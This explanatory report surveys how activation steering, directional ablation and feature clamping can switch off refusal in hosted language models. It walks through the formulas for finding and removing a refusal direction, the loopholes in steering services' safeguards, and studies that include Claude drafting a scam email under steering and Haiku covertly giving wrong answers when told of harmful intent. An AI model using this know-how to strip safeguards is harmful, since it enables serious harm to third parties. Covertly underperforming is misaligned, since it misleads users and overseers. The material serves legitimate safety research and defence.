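# Disabling refusal in hosted closed models through steering and activation editing

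## What is a steering interface, and what does it mean for a model to refuse?

A large language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time. The companies that build the strongest models usually run them on their own servers. Customers send requests over the internet and get answers back, but they cannot download the weights, the billions of numbers set during training that determine how the model computes. A model offered this way is called a hosted closed model. Some providers have also offered a steering interface, a control that lets an outside user change the numbers inside a hosted model while it writes.

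Researchers use steering to test what the parts of a model do, and developers use it to adjust tone or style. Safety training leads chat models to decline most direct requests for help with serious harm, but steering can stop them from declining by changing their internal numbers.

### Tokens, activations and features

A model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Each list then passes through a stack of layers. In the standard description, given in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), each layer computes something from the list and adds the result back in. One part of the layer, called attention, brings in information from earlier tokens, while another part works on each token's list separately. After the last layer, the model converts the list into a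 probability for every possible next token, picks one, and repeats the process. The running list is called the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is called an activation.

An activation in a large model holds thousands of numbers, which seldom mean much individually. Concepts seem to correspond instead to directions. A direction is a unit vector, a fixed pattern across all the numbers, and an activation can contain more or less of it. In a toy model whose activations have only two numbers, the direction (0.6, 0.8) might stand for "this text is in French". The activation (5, 0) contains 5 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 3 units of that direction and the activation (0, 5) contains 4, so the second would represent somewhat more French text than the first.

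Researchers call this idea the linear representation hypothesis, and it is an approximation. In *From Weights to Activations*, Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) argue that steering needs only a weaker claim: the pattern must be stable and widespread enough for edits to have predictable effects. They accept that this may not hold for some concepts, layers or models. Models also appear to hold more concepts than an activation has numbers, which is possible only if the concepts' directions are nearly, but not exactly, at right angles to one another. Pushing along one direction therefore also pushes slightly along many others, so an edit aimed at one concept can disturb something unrelated.

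To find out which directions a model uses, researchers often train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few items, called features, from a very large dictionary. Each feature has its own direction. The SAE is trained to rebuild the activation accurately while using few features. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, then a production model of the AI company Anthropic. Their largest dictionary had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. The rebuilt activations captured at least 65% of the variation in the originals, so the features missed up to 35% of it.

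One of the features was active on English text about the Golden Gate Bridge, on the opening of Wikipedia's article about it in several other languages, and on photographs of it, even though the SAE was trained only on text. When Templeton and colleagues held the feature at ten times its highest normal value, the model described itself as the bridge. In May 2024 Anthropic put a version of this model online for 24 hours. When asked how to spend ten dollars, it would recommend driving across the bridge and paying the toll.

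### Three controls, and how they differ from prompting and fine-tuning

The bridge demonstration used feature clamping, which fixes one SAE feature at a chosen value regardless of the input. A user can also add a steering vector, which shifts the model's activations by a set amount in a chosen direction. Directional ablation removes the component of each activation along a chosen direction and leaves the rest unchanged.

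The user may see little of this. Neuronpedia, a public website for studying the insides of models, has a typical steering interface, documented on its *Steering* page. A visitor searches for a feature by its description, sets its strength with a slider and types a message, and the site shows the normal and steered replies side by side. Signed-in users can also upload their own vectors. Programs can do the same by sending the prompt and the edit to Neuronpedia's server, up to 240 times an hour. The difference between picking from a list and uploading a vector matters a lot for safety, because a provider can inspect a list in advance, but an uploaded vector can point in any direction.

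Anthropic said that its bridge demonstration used neither a hidden instruction telling the model to play a bridge nor further training on bridge-related text. Ostermann and colleagues draw the same distinction by describing, roughly, a ball rolling through a landscape. Fine-tuning, which means further training on selected examples, changes the weights and so reshapes the landscape for every later user of that version. Prompting changes where the ball starts but leaves the landscape alone. Steering deflects the ball as it rolls. The provider can steer the model for one customer's request and not the next, and the weights remain the same.

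That means steering takes little compute and is easy to undo. It also means the text of a request might not reveal the edit sent with it. Ostermann and colleagues list as an open problem that steering might circumvent behaviour learned in safety training, and they describe the interaction between steering and safety training as poorly understood.

### What refusal is

A model gains most of its knowledge by training to predict text from an enormous collection, some of which is about dangerous subjects. Developers then fine-tune it to behave as an assistant that answers ordinary requests and declines harmful ones. Refusal is a learned behavior in which the model responds to a harmful request with an apology or an explanation instead of an answer.

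A model that learns to refuse usually keeps the underlying knowledge. The best evidence comes from removing the refusal. Arditi and colleagues studied 13 openly downloadable chat models, the largest with 72 billion weights, and in each one found a single direction whose removal made the model answer most requests it had been refusing. The answers were coherent, and the models' other abilities were largely intact. Removing a direction cannot teach a model chemistry or law, so the model must already have been able to write those answers. Developers also rely on this separation between refusal and knowledge. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 mentions a "helpful-only" version, without any safeguards, among the versions that exist during training. To remove the knowledge itself, a developer would have to keep it out of the training data or find a way to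 erase it, which is harder.

Customers can easily mistake a filter's block for a refusal by the model. Many providers run a text classifier, a separate model that checks the request or the answer and can block it. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, its API returns ordinary text when the model itself declines, but ends the answer with a special "refusal" code when a classifier intervenes. Classifiers can be quite narrow. Those described in Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* cover help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and they sometimes block legitimate requests by mistake.

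Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights but different safeguards. Anthropic released Fable to the general public with extra safeguards in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, and relaxed some of them in Mythos for vetted customers. Editing a model's activations can change the refusals it learned in training, but it does not switch off a separate classifier that reads only text.

### Who can do what

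The provider holds the weights and runs the model. The user writes the prompt, chooses the edit and reads the output, but has no copy of the weights and so cannot run the model locally, fine-tune it or trace its computation step by step. Prompts and outputs all pass through the provider, as does every edit before it takes effect.

The provider of a hosted closed model is in a much better position to defend it than the developer of an open one. Anyone who has downloaded a model can edit its activations where no provider can intervene, and Arditi and colleagues showed that the same change can be made permanent in the weights. The provider of a hosted model can decline to offer certain features, alter an edit before applying it, train the model to withstand edits, check the text, or choose its customers. Testing whether any of these defenses works well enough requires a way to measure refusal.

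### How researchers measure refusal

The usual way to measure refusal is to send a model a fixed set of harmful requests and count how many it refuses. A common choice is the set in *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024), which has 100 requests in ten categories based on OpenAI's usage policies. A little over half were new, and the rest came from earlier collections. Each is paired with a harmless request on the same topic. For example, one harmful request concerns running a fraudulent charity, and the harmless one asks for a description of businesses that have misused donations.

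Tests like this produce three rates. The harmful compliance rate is the share of plainly worded harmful requests that the model answers harmfully. The attack success rate is the same share for jailbreak attempts, which are requests disguised or rewritten to get past the model's training. The false refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the model declines.

The harmful compliance rate is the most informative of the three measures for steering, because the request is plain and any change must come from the edit. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) started with models that, before steering, gave no harmful answers to the 100 JailbreakBench requests. The false refusal rate is a necessary check on the other two measures, because a model that declines everything has a perfect record on harmful requests but is useless. Developers therefore tend to report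 results for both harmful and benign requests. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 had high rates of harmless responses to harmful requests and refused few benign ones. A model can also do well on one kind of request and less well on the other. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 rarely refused benign requests but gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

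Researchers usually have too many answers to read, so they use an automatic judge to decide which ones count as harmful. The crudest kind searches for stock refusal phrases, such as "I'm sorry", and counts every answer without one as a successful attack. Better judges are language models with written instructions. Chao and colleagues compared six judges with the majority view of three experts on 300 prompts and answers. Phrase matching agreed with the experts 56% of the time and wrongly flagged 64% of the harmless cases as harmful. The best judge, a version of Meta's Llama 3, agreed with them 91% of the time.

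Phrase matching works badly on answers that neither refuse nor help, and steering produces many of these. An edit that is too strong can make a model repeat itself or produce gibberish. Suppose a steered model gives 100 answers to harmful requests: 40 refusals, 35 gibberish answers and 25 usable ones. Checking only for apologies would give a compliance rate of 60%, but the rate relevant to harm is 25%.

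Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, explain why the lower figure is the right one. To help someone do harm, a model must be both willing and able to give the information, and jailbreaks that make a model more willing often make it less able. Their judge therefore scores a refusal as zero and any other answer as the average of two ratings from 0 to 1, for how specific and how convincing it is. Gibberish scores zero, the same as a refusal. Compared with human ratings of 1,361 answers, phrase matching overstated success by 0.48 on average on that scale, while the new judge was off by about 0.01.

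Korznikov and colleagues apply the same rule and always class incoherent, repetitive or nonsensical answers as safe. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026), a study of safety across languages, does the same. This rule makes a model look safe if it has lost the ability to refuse along with most of its other abilities. Arditi and colleagues address this by scoring separately whether an answer contains a refusal phrase and whether its content is harmful. Testing the steered model on ordinary tasks also helps.

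Korznikov and colleagues report 94% precision for their judge, which means that about six in every hundred answers flagged as harmful were not. Precision does not measure how many harmful answers the judge missed. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) found close agreement between its model judge and a human annotator, while a phrase detector run on the same answers missed most of the unsafe ones. Chao and colleagues had seen the opposite error. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that judges with high validation scores can become unreliable on distorted text and on models other than those used to validate them. Both conditions apply to steered models, so small differences between two published rates may mean very little.

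The measured compliance rate also depends on how many times each request is sent. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, an older open model, a hundred times each, without any disguise or edit. It counted a request as a success if any of the hundred answers passed the judge. The success rate was 100% by phrase matching and 50% by a model judge using Souly and colleagues' criteria, and some of the answers were incoherent or off the subject. Chance explains part of this. If each try has a 1% probability of success and the tries are independent, 90 tries give about a 60% probability of at least one success. A compliance rate based on one answer per request therefore doesn't measure the risk posed by a user who can keep asking.

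## Who has let outsiders steer a hosted model, and on what terms?

Outsiders have had few chances to steer a closed model. In 2024 Anthropic let the public try one edit for a day and invited developers to apply for access to a wider choice of edits. The other public steering services run open models, such as Meta's Llama, which anyone can download.

### Anthropic's two experiments

Anthropic called its bridge demonstration Golden Gate Claude. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) wrote in *Golden Gate Claude* that visitors clicked a small bridge icon on Claude's ordinary chat page and then typed whatever they liked. They could turn the edited model on or off, but Anthropic had already chosen the feature and its strength, so they could not change the edit to target refusal. In its announcement, Anthropic noted that the same technique could change the strength of features related to dangerous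 computer code, criminal activity or deception.

The Beta Steering API, an interface for developers' own programs, gave outsiders more control by letting them adjust Claude's features themselves. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's "Beta Steering API" offers developers a sneak peek*, it grew out of Anthropic's research on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. On the application form, Anthropic offered access to "a subset of Claude's internal features", along with documentation, example code and possibly a Slack channel shared with its staff. It warned that it could not admit everyone and asked applicants who they were and what they planned to do.

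Applicants had to agree not to use the interface in production systems or customer-facing apps, and not to use steering to cause harm or bypass Claude's ethical training. Anthropic could monitor their use and revoke access at any time, for any reason. The ban on bypassing ethical training suggests that Anthropic thought users might manage it, and the terms could deter such an edit without technically preventing it. The form does not name the available features or the range of steering strengths, so it is unclear whether a developer could have weakened a feature tied to refusal.

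### Goodfire's service for Llama

Goodfire, an interpretability company, opened a similar service in September 2024 for a small open model, Llama 3 8B. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* describes the method. The company trained an SAE on activations from one layer of the model and let users change the values of the SAE's features. Because an SAE never rebuilds an activation perfectly, Goodfire kept the part the features missed and added it back after each edit.

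For example, suppose an activation is (5, 2). The SAE represents it as 4 units of a feature with direction (1, 0) and 2 units of a feature with direction (0, 1), which add up to (4, 2) and leave out (1, 0). If a user raises the second feature from 2 to 6, the features add up to (4, 6). Adding back the missing (1, 0) gives (5, 6), so the edit changes only the number the user meant to change.

Goodfire also limited the strength of these edits. It recorded the highest value each feature reached on a set of sample texts and let users choose any value between that number and its negative. If a feature's highest value was 8, a user could set it anywhere from −8 to 8. Setting a feature to zero removes it. An SAE does not produce negative values by itself, but a user could set one to push the activation away from the feature's direction. Anthropic's bridge experiment had far exceeded this kind of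 limit.

In December 2024 Goodfire launched Ember, an API that let anyone with a key steer Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. According to Goodfire's *Quickstart*, developers could search for a feature by meaning, compare two sets of example texts to find features that distinguished them, or describe the result they wanted and let the software choose the edit. They could also make an edit take effect only when another feature was active, for example so that the model told jokes only when it was talking like a pirate.

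Goodfire made Llama harder to jailbreak with a conditional edit that turned up the model's refusal feature when the system detected signs of a jailbreak attempt. This is a legitimate reason to keep refusal in a feature catalogue, but a control that can turn refusal up may also be able to turn it down. Before launching Ember, Goodfire removed features that it associated with harmful content, filtered requests and answers, and let safety researchers apply for access to the removed features.

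Those protections applied only to people using Goodfire's servers. In January 2025 the company published the SAEs themselves, according to its *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*. Since Llama was already downloadable, anyone with enough computing power could now run the model and the SAEs without Goodfire's text filters. By February 2026 the company had deprecated its demo and API, according to a notice it added to *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*. Its newer platform, Silico, instead lets customers upload or connect their own models to study or steer, under the *Silico Terms of Use*.

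### Services that accept any vector

The public website Neuronpedia continues to offer steering on open models. Its catalogue now includes Goodfire's features for Llama 3.3 70B, so users can still steer a hosted copy of the model with them. Users can also upload their own vectors, made, for example, by comparing the model's activations on two contrasting sets of prompts.

Neuronpedia applies a vector in one of three ways. Take the activation (5, 2), a vector (1, 0) and a strength of 3:

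- Simple addition adds three copies of the vector, giving (8, 2).
- Orthogonal decomposition multiplies the part of the activation that lies along the vector by the strength and keeps the rest, giving (15, 2). Multiplying by zero instead would give (0, 2), which is directional ablation.
- A projection cap stops the activation from going past the chosen strength along the vector, giving (3, 2). An activation of (1, 2) would stay as it was.

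The projection cap can serve as a safety measure, and one of Neuronpedia's tools uses it to keep a model in its usual assistant persona. For simple addition, users can choose positive or negative strengths, and a separate setting multiplies the strength of every feature at once. The documentation gives no maximum strength, and the hourly request limit restricts only how quickly users can experiment.

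The legal terms are also light. Neuronpedia's *Privacy Policy & Terms of Use* prohibits illegal activity and abuse of other users, but adds, "We're not sure how you could use Neuronpedia to do anything illegal". The terms do not mention filtering prompts or answers. The site stores users' steering results, mainly to avoid recomputing them.

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a research service funded by the US National Science Foundation, gives users even more control. They can examine and change every step of a hosted model's computation, according to NDIF's *The Fabric*. Researchers in education or science can use the service if they have a US affiliation or a collaborator with one. The hosted models are all open and include several sizes of Llama 3.1 and versions of DeepSeek-R1. A researcher describes an experiment in code, which the software sends to NDIF's servers to run. *NNsight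 and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Prakash and colleagues, 2024) presents this as a way for many users to share hardware and loaded models. Most universities could not afford to run a very large model alone.

NDIF's designers hoped to extend the approach to closed models. In *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight*, David Bau (2024) proposed letting outsiders study such models without obtaining the weights. One of his safeguards was a limit on downloads. At two bytes per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up 2,000 gigabytes. If all users together could download only 5 gigabytes a day, copying it would take at least 400 days, giving the provider plenty of time to notice. The limit protects the weights, but it would not stop someone from disabling refusal, because a harmful answer might take up only a few kilobytes.

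### Access to closed models since 2025

No leading AI company appears to have made a new public offer of steering on a closed model in 2025 or 2026. NDIF contrasts its service with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, whose users can send inputs and receive outputs but cannot observe or change the computation in between. Shiller encountered the same restriction in *LLM Introspection* (December 2026) while reviewing experiments in which researchers insert a concept into a model's activations and ask the model whether it notices anything. He could test open models, but only the developers of closed models could run these experiments on the models most likely to be able to notice the insertion.

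Outside safety evaluators have often had little more access than ordinary customers. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) describe three levels of access. Black-box access covers only inputs and outputs, grey-box access reveals some internal information, and white-box access includes activations and the ability to fine-tune the model. Charnock and colleagues found that companies often restrict evaluators to black-box access and give them days instead of weeks. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but does not explain what that means in practice.

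One reason evaluators want steering is that some models can tell when they are being tested and may behave better because of it. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports that Anthropic suppressed internal representations of this awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and saw some kinds of misaligned behavior increase. Apollo, which tests models for deception, asked companies that use such methods to give outside evaluators "steerable endpoints" with equivalent functions. The request suggests that evaluators did not routinely have them in May 2026.

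*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* (2026) attributes companies' reluctance to give outside evaluators deep access to the risk of exposing trade secrets, and proposes special hardware and controls on what data can leave the system. Charnock and colleagues also mention that an evaluator might misuse a less restricted model, but they think technical and legal safeguards can probably manage the risks.

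Some evaluators have since begun working inside the companies. In September 2026, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* argued for giving evaluators the same access as employees, partly because serious problems can arise long before a model is ready for release. The following month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that the company had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. Such access could extend to steering, but it goes to a selected organisation, and developers and university researchers cannot simply sign up for it.

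### How the terms compare

The table lists the terms of the five services that let outsiders use a steered model. "None stated" means the service's published terms or instructions do not mention a restriction, though one may still exist.

| Service | Whose model | Catalogue or free vectors | Limits on sign and strength | Text filtering | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Claude | Anthropic's closed Claude 3 Sonnet | One feature | Fixed by Anthropic | None stated | Anyone on Claude's website, for 24 hours |
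| Beta Steering API | Anthropic's closed Claude | Catalogue: a subset of features | None stated | None stated, but Anthropic could monitor use | Selected applicants |
| Goodfire's preview and Ember | Meta's open Llama | Catalogue, with some features removed | In the preview, up to the highest observed value in either direction | Requests and answers | The public; Ember required a key |
| Neuronpedia | Various developers' open models | Both | Either sign; no maximum stated | None stated | The public; uploading vectors requires signing in |
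| NDIF | Various developers' open models | Free vectors and other changes to the computation | None stated | None stated | Researchers and educators with a US affiliation or collaborator |

### Why a catalogue and free vectors pose different problems

Because a catalogue of features is finite, a provider can test each one before release, remove those that look dangerous and limit how far the rest can be adjusted. But it is hard to know what each feature does. Goodfire had Claude label each feature from texts that activated it. This worked well for many features but poorly for many of the most influential ones, which were often active on punctuation or on special tokens that mark the structure of a chat. A label may also describe the text that activates a feature correctly but miss the effect of turning the feature up.

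Users can also combine features. Suppose a catalogue offers only the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). Adding 3 units of the first and 4 of the second produces (3, 4), which is 5 units of (0.6, 0.8), a direction that is not on the list. If users can choose any strength, positive or negative, they can build every two-number vector from these two features. The same is true in a real model if the catalogue has enough features pointing in sufficiently different directions. A provider that checks features individually may therefore miss a harmful combination.

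Limits on sign and strength restrict which edits a user can build. If the provider allows only positive values up to 4, the user can still build (3, 4) but not (−3, −4) or (30, 40). The provider has to limit the combined edit as well as each feature, because many small edits can add up to a large one.

When users can submit any vector, the provider has no list of edits to review and usually no description of what an edit is for, so it has to judge each vector from its numbers when the request arrives. A label such as "formal tone" doesn't prove what the vector does, and even a vector meant to be harmless might overlap with a direction the model uses for refusal.

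Users who can upload steering vectors to a closed model may not know which ones to upload. People usually make these vectors by reading the model's activations on contrasting prompts, and an interface that only accepts edits does not reveal those activations. A catalogue restricts users' choices but gives them labelled directions that the provider has already found. The safety of a service that accepts any vector therefore depends partly on whether it also lets users read activations.

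### What services for open models can tell us

Neuronpedia, Ember and NDIF show that a provider can run edits for many outside users without sending them the weights. They are weaker evidence of what would happen if a company offered the same controls on its best closed model. Someone who wants a version of Llama that does not refuse can make one privately and gains little by using a monitored website. So even if nobody abused these services, that would be little evidence of how people would use a closed model they could not get any other way.

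The possible harm differs too, because the most capable closed models can do more than the Llama models on these services. A closed model may also have different safety training and stronger text classifiers, which could make an edit less effective. Researchers can study how steering affects refusal in open models, but a provider still has to test its own model with its safeguards in place.

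## How can steering switch refusal off?

Whether a model refuses depends on its activations. These differ on average between harmful and harmless requests, and the difference influences the first words of the answer. Someone who can edit the activations can shrink this difference without changing the text of the request, so that the model responds roughly as it would to a harmless one.

### Finding the refusal direction

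Researchers usually find the refusal direction by subtracting one average from another. They run the model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, record activations at the same point in the computation, and average each set. If μ is the average for the harmful requests and ν the average for the harmless ones, the refusal direction is:

r = (μ − ν) / ‖μ − ν‖

Here ‖μ − ν‖ is the length of the difference between the averages. Dividing by it makes r a unit vector, which keeps the difference's direction but not its length.

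Suppose each activation in a toy model has three numbers. Two harmful requests produce (5, 1, 2) and (3, 1, 2), which average (4, 1, 2). Two harmless requests produce (1, 0, 2) and (1, 2, 2), which average (1, 1, 2). Dividing the difference between the averages, (3, 0, 0), by its length, 3, gives r = (1, 0, 0). The second number varies between the harmless requests, but this variation cancels out in the average.

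The subtraction picks up anything that differs between the two sets. If every harmful request were long and every harmless one short, r would partly measure length. Even if the sets differed only in harmfulness, r would show only that the model's activations differ, not that this difference causes refusal. To test that, researchers have to edit the activations and see whether the model's behavior changes.

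### The formulas for the three edits

In the formulas below, h is an activation before the edit and h′ is the same activation afterwards. Addition shifts the activation by a fixed amount:

h′ = h + a·v

The steering vector v sets the direction in which the activation moves, and the number a sets how far. If v is the refusal direction, a positive a pushes the model toward refusing and a negative a pushes it away. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this formula to study refusal alongside other reasons a model might decline, such as an ambiguous question or a gap in its knowledge.

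Directional ablation removes whatever the activation contains of the refusal direction:

h′ = h − r(r·h)

The term r·h is the sum of the products of the matching numbers in r and h, and it measures how much of r is in h. Multiplying r by this amount gives a vector, and subtracting that vector from h removes all of r. The activation determines how much to remove, so the user doesn't choose a strength.

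Feature clamping sets one SAE feature to a chosen value:

h′ = h + (c − f(h))·d

Here f(h) is the feature's current value, c is the value the user wants, and d is the feature's direction. The formula follows from how an SAE rebuilds an activation. Templeton and colleagues write the rebuilt activation as a constant vector plus the sum of each feature's value times its direction, so changing one value from f(h) to c adds (c − f(h)) times d to the sum. The rest of the activation stays the same, including the part that the SAE failed to capture.

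The model computes new activations for every token it writes, so the software has to repeat the edit each time. Later layers can also write a removed direction back into the residual stream, so Arditi and colleagues ablated the direction throughout the model, which kept it out of the stream entirely.

### A toy model that refuses

Suppose the toy model refuses whenever the first number in its activation is greater than 2. A harmful request produces h = (4, 1, 2), so the model refuses. The table shows what happens when a user edits this activation with r = (1, 0, 0) or with another unit vector, v = (−0.6, 0.8, 0).

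| Edit | Calculation | Result | Does the model refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | (4, 1, 2) | Yes |
| Subtract 1 × r | (4, 1, 2) − (1, 0, 0) | (3, 1, 2) | Yes |
| Subtract 3 × r | (4, 1, 2) − (3, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 2) | No |
| Ablate r | (4, 1, 2) − 4 × (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 2) | No |
| Add 5 × v | (4, 1, 2) + (−3, 4, 0) | (1, 5, 2) | No |

Subtraction works only if the amount is about right. Subtracting 1 is too little. Subtracting 10 would give (−6, 1, 2), which is far from any activation the model normally produces, and a real model might then output gibberish. Ablation reduces the first number to 0 whatever its size. If that number were 40, subtracting 3 would leave 37 and the model would still refuse. In experiments by Arditi and colleagues, ablation also appeared to disturb the prediction of ordinary text less than editing by addition did.

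In the last row, most of v lies along the second number, which might stand for a formal tone. A user who adds 5 × v gets 4 more units of formality and, as a side effect, loses 3 units of refusal. A provider that labelled v by its main effect would call it "formal tone" and see no reason to block it. This is mathematically possible, but experiments are needed to find out whether vectors for harmless concepts also reduce refusal in real models.

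The side effect depends on how far v points against r and how strongly the user applies it. After the edit, the amount of refusal is r·h + a(r·v), which here is 4 − 0.6a. It falls to the threshold of 2 when a is about 3.3. If v pointed only slightly against r, with r·v = −0.1, a would have to reach 20. By then the second number would have grown by almost 20, and a real model might stop writing sensible text before it stopped refusing.

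Clamping can produce the same edit as addition, but the amount it adds varies between requests. Suppose v is also the direction of an SAE feature, and the SAE calculates the feature's value as v·h, replacing any negative result with zero. For the activation (4, 1, 2), v·h is −1.6, so the feature's value is 0. Clamping it to 5 adds 5 × v and ends the refusal, as in the table. For another harmful request with the activation (4, 5.5, 2), the feature's value is already 2. Clamping it to 5 adds only 3 × v, giving (2.2, 7.9, 2), and the model still refuses. So a provider that tests a clamped feature on one request can't assume it will have the same effect on others.

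### The founding result in open models

Arditi and colleagues found a refusal direction in 13 open models from five families, the smallest of which had 1.8 billion weights. They calculated each model's direction from one set of requests and tested it on others, so it couldn't succeed just by fitting the examples it came from.

Ablating the direction led the models to answer harmful requests from JailbreakBench that they had previously refused. The researchers then added the direction while the models responded to 100 harmless requests, and the models began to refuse those. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, one model refused, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

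Together, the ablation and addition tests show that, in these models, removing the direction is enough to suppress refusal and adding it is enough to cause it. Both tests were necessary because ablation alone might have stopped refusal by damaging something refusal needs, and addition alone might have shown only that the direction is one of several ways to trigger refusal.

The researchers tested the original and edited models on general knowledge, science and school mathematics to see how the edit affected other abilities. For the largest model in each family, scores on these standard tests changed by no more than 1.5 percentage points, and some rose. But all five of these models scored 1.0 to 3.5 points lower on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Some of its questions are about misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracy theories, which are close to subjects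 that models often refuse to discuss, so the edit may have changed how the models handled them.

The edit's effect can depend on the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that comes before the user's message. This matters particularly for hosted models. The researchers ran the edited models on 159 harmful requests with and without each model's default system prompt. With its default prompt, which contains explicit safety guidelines, the edited 70-billion-weight Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 4.4% of the requests, compared with 62.9% without it. For the smallest Llama 2 model, the rates were 22.6% and 79.9%. The Qwen models' default prompts are minimal and made little difference. The largest Qwen model gave harmful answers to 78.0% of the requests with the prompt and 79.2% without it.

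The Llama 2 result is encouraging because the provider of a hosted model can enforce its own system prompt, but the result may not apply to other models. Further analysis by Arditi and colleagues suggested that the wording of the prompts did not fully explain the difference between the two model families, and that the families may respond differently to system prompts in general.

The researchers described their work as an existence proof and warned that it might not apply to larger or proprietary models. They also didn't know what the direction represents. It might represent "harm" or "danger", with refusal as a consequence, or it might have no simple meaning. That uncertainty makes it harder for a provider to know which other edits will affect refusal.

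### What later research changed

Later research supports the view that refusal is easy to steer, but suggests that models represent it in a more complex way than earlier work described. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found different directions for 11 categories of refusal, though ablating a component these directions share still suppressed refusal broadly.

Researchers have also used the refusal direction as a defense. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) steered models toward refusing when they faced jailbreaks. A single direction controlled refusal in every model architecture tested, for every type of attack except those that asked the model to adopt a persona. Steering on every request made the model refuse 86% of harmless ones. When a detector first checked for signs of harm, it refused 12% of them, the same as with no defense.

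Steering can also strengthen a model against persona attacks. Anthropic steered open models, including Llama 3.3 70B, toward their usual assistant persona during 1,100 jailbreak attempts covering 44 categories of harm. The models gave significantly fewer harmful responses, instead refusing or discussing the subject safely and constructively. So a provider that removed every control affecting refusal would also remove a tool for making models safer.

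Automatic judges can still mistake broken text for compliance. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, this happened when a rival defense pushed one model so hard that it wrote repetitive text. To avoid this mistake, *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) counts ablation as successful only when the model stops refusing and answers coherently.

### Evidence from Claude

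The evidence from closed models is more limited. The experiments below all come from Anthropic, which has access to the activations of its own Claude models, and outsiders can't easily repeat them. Most examine a few examples or one kind of task, so they show that steering can affect refusal in a closed model, but not how often a steered model would answer harmful requests.

#### A scam email from Claude 3 Sonnet

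In May 2024 Anthropic reported that a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet became active when the model read a scam email, and presumed that the feature helped the model recognize such emails and warn people about them. Claude would normally refuse to write a scam email, but it drafted one when the researchers activated the feature strongly enough.

The feature probably had a protective use when Claude was reading, but it undermined refusal when Claude was writing. This could have happened in at least two ways. The feature's direction might point partly against refusal, like v in the toy model. Or it might have made the words of a scam email more likely than the words of a refusal, with little change along the refusal direction. The example doesn't show which happened. The difference matters because protecting the refusal direction would help in the first case but might do nothing in the second.

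Anthropic added that its users could not "strip safeguards and manipulate models in this way". That was a fair description of ordinary customers because they could only send text. A steering interface that offered the scam-email feature at sufficient strength would have let them strip safeguards in the same way.

#### Tracing refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used circuit tracing to try to follow the steps that lead to a refusal, whereas the scam-email test changed one feature and looked at the result. They built a replacement for part of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller production model, from 30 million features that people can often interpret. For a given prompt, they then mapped which features raised or lowered others in the steps leading to the next word.

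One prompt was a request to advertise cleaning with bleach and ammonia, which produce a toxic gas when mixed. Haiku would advertise either product alone but refused to advertise the two together, so its refusal depended on inferring the danger from the combination.

Across a wider range of harmful prompts, the researchers found that features for particular dangers fed into more general "harmful request" features, which then led to refusal. They hypothesize that the model learns about many separate kinds of harm during pretraining, when it learns to predict text, and that fine-tuning later connects them to a general refusal response. In support of this, they found very few refusal features when they trained their feature dictionaries only on ordinary text like that used in pretraining.

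If the hypothesis is right, an edit could interrupt refusal at several points. It could weaken the model's representation of a particular danger, the general sense that a request is harmful, or the refusal itself. Lindsey and colleagues found several dozen influential features that fell loosely into groups, and concluded that refusal is more complicated than a single yes-or-no test along a line. Their maps are incomplete. The method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they selected successful cases to publish.

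Steering can also make a model answer questions it would normally decline because it doesn't know the answer. When asked which sport a person with an unfamiliar name played, Haiku normally said it couldn't answer. When the researchers strengthened features associated with knowing the answer, it named a sport, apparently at random.

In a follow-up in *Circuits Updates*, Chen and Lindsey (2025) traced Haiku's refusal of a request for dangerous instructions that was thinly disguised with unusual spelling. Features for harmful requests drove the refusal, but when the researchers looked for what had activated those features, they mostly reached parts of the computation that their method couldn't interpret. Haiku also refused a harmless safety question written with the same spelling, and the tracing did not explain why. A provider could face the same difficulty when trying to list everything that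 influences refusal.

#### One feature that made Haiku withhold answers

Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, found a case where a single feature had a large effect. They gave Haiku 129 two-choice questions, and it answered all of them correctly. When they added a statement that the user intended to do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about the same as guessing. The model often chose the wrong answer without openly refusing.

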